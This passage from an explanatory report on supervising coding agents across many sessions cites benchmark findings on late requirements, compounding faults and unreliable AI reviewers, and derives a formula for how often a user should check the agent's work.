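Learning a requirement late therefore seems to add work more than it reduces correctness, at least on small tasks where the user eventually states it. Correctness may suffer more on larger tasks. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which tests agents on building new software for a simulated client, found that both models it compared scored higher when they finished asking questions before they started coding.

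Users can't avoid adding some requirements later. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reconstructed programming tasks from real sessions and found that 87.6% of them depended on something the user said after the opening message. About 14% spanned several sessions.

A mistake that nobody notices can do more harm than a late request. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten agents carry out chains of 20 requests taken from real projects' histories. Each request was a new session that started from the agent's existing code, and hidden tests checked the result. Agents completed 66% to 84% of individual requests, but on average only 51% of chains ended with every test passing.

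A request was about twice as likely to fail if the code it built on was already broken. This is partly because hard requests tend to come together, but agents still failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when they started the same requests from the developers' code. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 96.5% of the time when the code had no earlier failures and 78.1% when it had three or more. Agents rarely repaired the damage, which fits the 1.9% success rate Pan and colleagues found for agents that inherited old failures.

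### Calculating a checking interval

Checking too often wastes time, and checking too rarely means redoing more work. Suppose a check takes a minutes, a divergence starts with probability q in each session, and each affected session takes c minutes to redo. If the user checks every n sessions, checking costs a/n minutes per session. A divergence is equally likely to start in any of the n sessions, so it affects (n + 1)/2 of them on average before the check. The total cost per session is

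a/n + qc(n + 1)/2

Adding a session to the interval saves about a/n² on checking and adds qc/2 to the cost of redoing work. The best interval is where these are equal:

n = √(2a / (qc))

Suppose a check takes 30 minutes, the chance of a divergence is 0.1 per session, and each affected session takes 60 minutes to redo. These inputs are invented, because no study has measured them in projects lasting weeks. The formula gives an interval between checks of √(60/6) = √10, or about three sessions.

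The last column of the table covers a case in which each affected session takes longer to redo than the one before it. The first takes 60 minutes, the second 120, the third 180 and so on.

| Sessions between checks | Checking, minutes per session | Redoing work, minutes per session | Total | Total if delay compounds the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 15 | 9 | 24 | 27 |
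| 3 | 10 | 12 | 22 | 30 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 18 | 24 | 48 |
| 10 | 3 | 33 | 36 | 135 |

When time losses are constant, checking every two to five sessions is nearly as good as checking every three, so rough estimates are enough. If the true chance of a divergence were 0.05, for instance, the best interval would be four or five sessions, but checking every three would waste only one extra minute per session.

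If the harm from a fault compounds the longer it goes undetected, the best interval between checks falls to two sessions, and long gaps become much more harmful. Whether it compounds depends on the work. Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that it does when later requests build on the fault. Jiang and colleagues' comparison of early and late requirements within a session was inconclusive.

Averages also don't show which sessions matter most. Cuadron and Gupta advise users to check a piece of work before building on it. In the budgeting app, the user can wait to check a change to a button's colour, but should check the budget rules before asking for three screens that use them, even if the last check was only one session ago.

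### Imperfect checks and repairs

The formula assumes that every check finds the divergence and leads to a full repair. Let d be the chance that it does both. A divergence that survives a check continues for another n sessions, so the best interval becomes

n = √(2a / (qc(2/d − 1)))

If d is 0.5, this gives 1.8, or about two sessions, and the lowest total rises from 22 to 36 minutes per session. Making checks more reliable may therefore help more than making them more frequent. More frequent checks don't help at all if they all miss the same fault, for example because the requirement isn't in the intent record.

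AI reviewers may be poor at detecting divergence. When Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to judge finished code, seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three caught more of them but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. If a reviewer caught only a fifth of divergences and every catch led to a repair, the best schedule under the formula would be to check after every session.

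Repairs can also fail. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents told of a failure met all current requirements within two revisions in only 15.4% of cases. Of the requirements that had already worked, 11.4% failed a later check. It is therefore worth rechecking the whole list after a repair, not only the item that failed.

Even brief feedback is useful. Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and let them try once more. The average share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%, and a repaired mistake no longer made the next request more likely to fail. One round of feedback that named the failed tests helped about as much as three rounds that didn't.

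False alarms make frequent checking less worthwhile because the user has to investigate them. If a fifth of the checks in the example led to an hour of needless investigation, the average check would take 42 minutes instead of 30, and the best interval between checks would rise to almost four sessions. Agents seem to tolerate occasional false alarms. When Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected one in ten correct submissions, the share of completed chains fell by at most two percentage points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit of checking.

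Automatic tests change the calculation most. If running them takes the user one minute, the formula gives an interval of less than one session, so they should run after every session. The 30-minute review can then cover what can't be tested automatically, such as whether the user still wants the monthly summary.
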